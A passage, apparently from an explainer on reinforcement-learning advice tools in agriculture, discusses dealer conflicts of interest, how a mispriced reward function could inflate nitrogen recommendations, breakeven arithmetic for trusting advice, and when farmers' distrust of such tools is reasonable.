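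The same dealer may also hold the customer's data. CropLife/Purdue (2025) tracks how dealers manage farm-level data to help customers make decisions. A dealer that ran an RL service could hold the farm's records, recommend a product and sell it.

The flat profit curve would make a biased recommendation hard to notice. On the invented field from the first section, applying 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare above the best rate lowers the farmer's profit by only 2 euros per hectare but adds 10 euros to the fertilizer bill. Across 1,000 hectares, the dealer sells 10,000 euros more fertilizer and the farmers together lose 2,000 euros in profit.

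Entering too low a nitrogen price in the reward function is enough to produce this result without anyone tampering with the policy, as the apparent mix-up over units in the Dutch wheat study suggests. A grower or an independent adviser can guard against this by asking which prices and costs the reward includes, and by comparing the recommended rate with a public one such as MRTN. In the MorganMyers survey, 60 percent of retailers themselves had little or no trust in AI's business recommendations, although fewer than 40 took part.

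*Precision Agriculture and Its Influence on Agrarian Decision-Making* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, concludes that profit-seeking corporations drive digital agriculture from the top down, which widens the gap between developers and users. The dissertation draws on the experiences and views of farmers, advisers and others, so it helps explain why people distrust these tools, but it does not measure whether the tools' recommendations favor the companies.

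### When distrust is reasonable

Whether to follow advice depends on the size of the possible gain and loss as well as the chance of success. If p is the chance that the advice is right, following it pays on average when:

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

In simulations of Dutch wheat, one policy that chose its own measurements earned about 13 euros per hectare more than a fixed schedule, while another earned 110 euros less than standard practice on sandy soil. If advice gained 13 euros when right and lost 110 when wrong, it would have to be right at least 89 percent of the time to break even. The success rates in the German survey ranged from 85 to 95 percent, so an adviser or tool at the lower end would lose the farmer money. A farmer who demands a better record from new software may be responding sensibly to small gains and occasional large losses.

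Distrust is especially reasonable when a policy has been used only in simulation, when the farm's soil or sensors differ from those in training, or when the seller will not disclose the reward function. It is harder to justify when trials on similar land have compared the advice with good local practice and all the results are public. Human advisers deserve the same scrutiny, since they used the yield-goal rule for decades with very little data to support it.

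Farmers can also adjust how much they risk. They can easily reverse a change to one irrigation date after the next soil reading, but not a whole season's nitrogen plan. A grower could begin with small decisions, write down what the policy recommended and what happened, and let it influence larger decisions only if the record is good.
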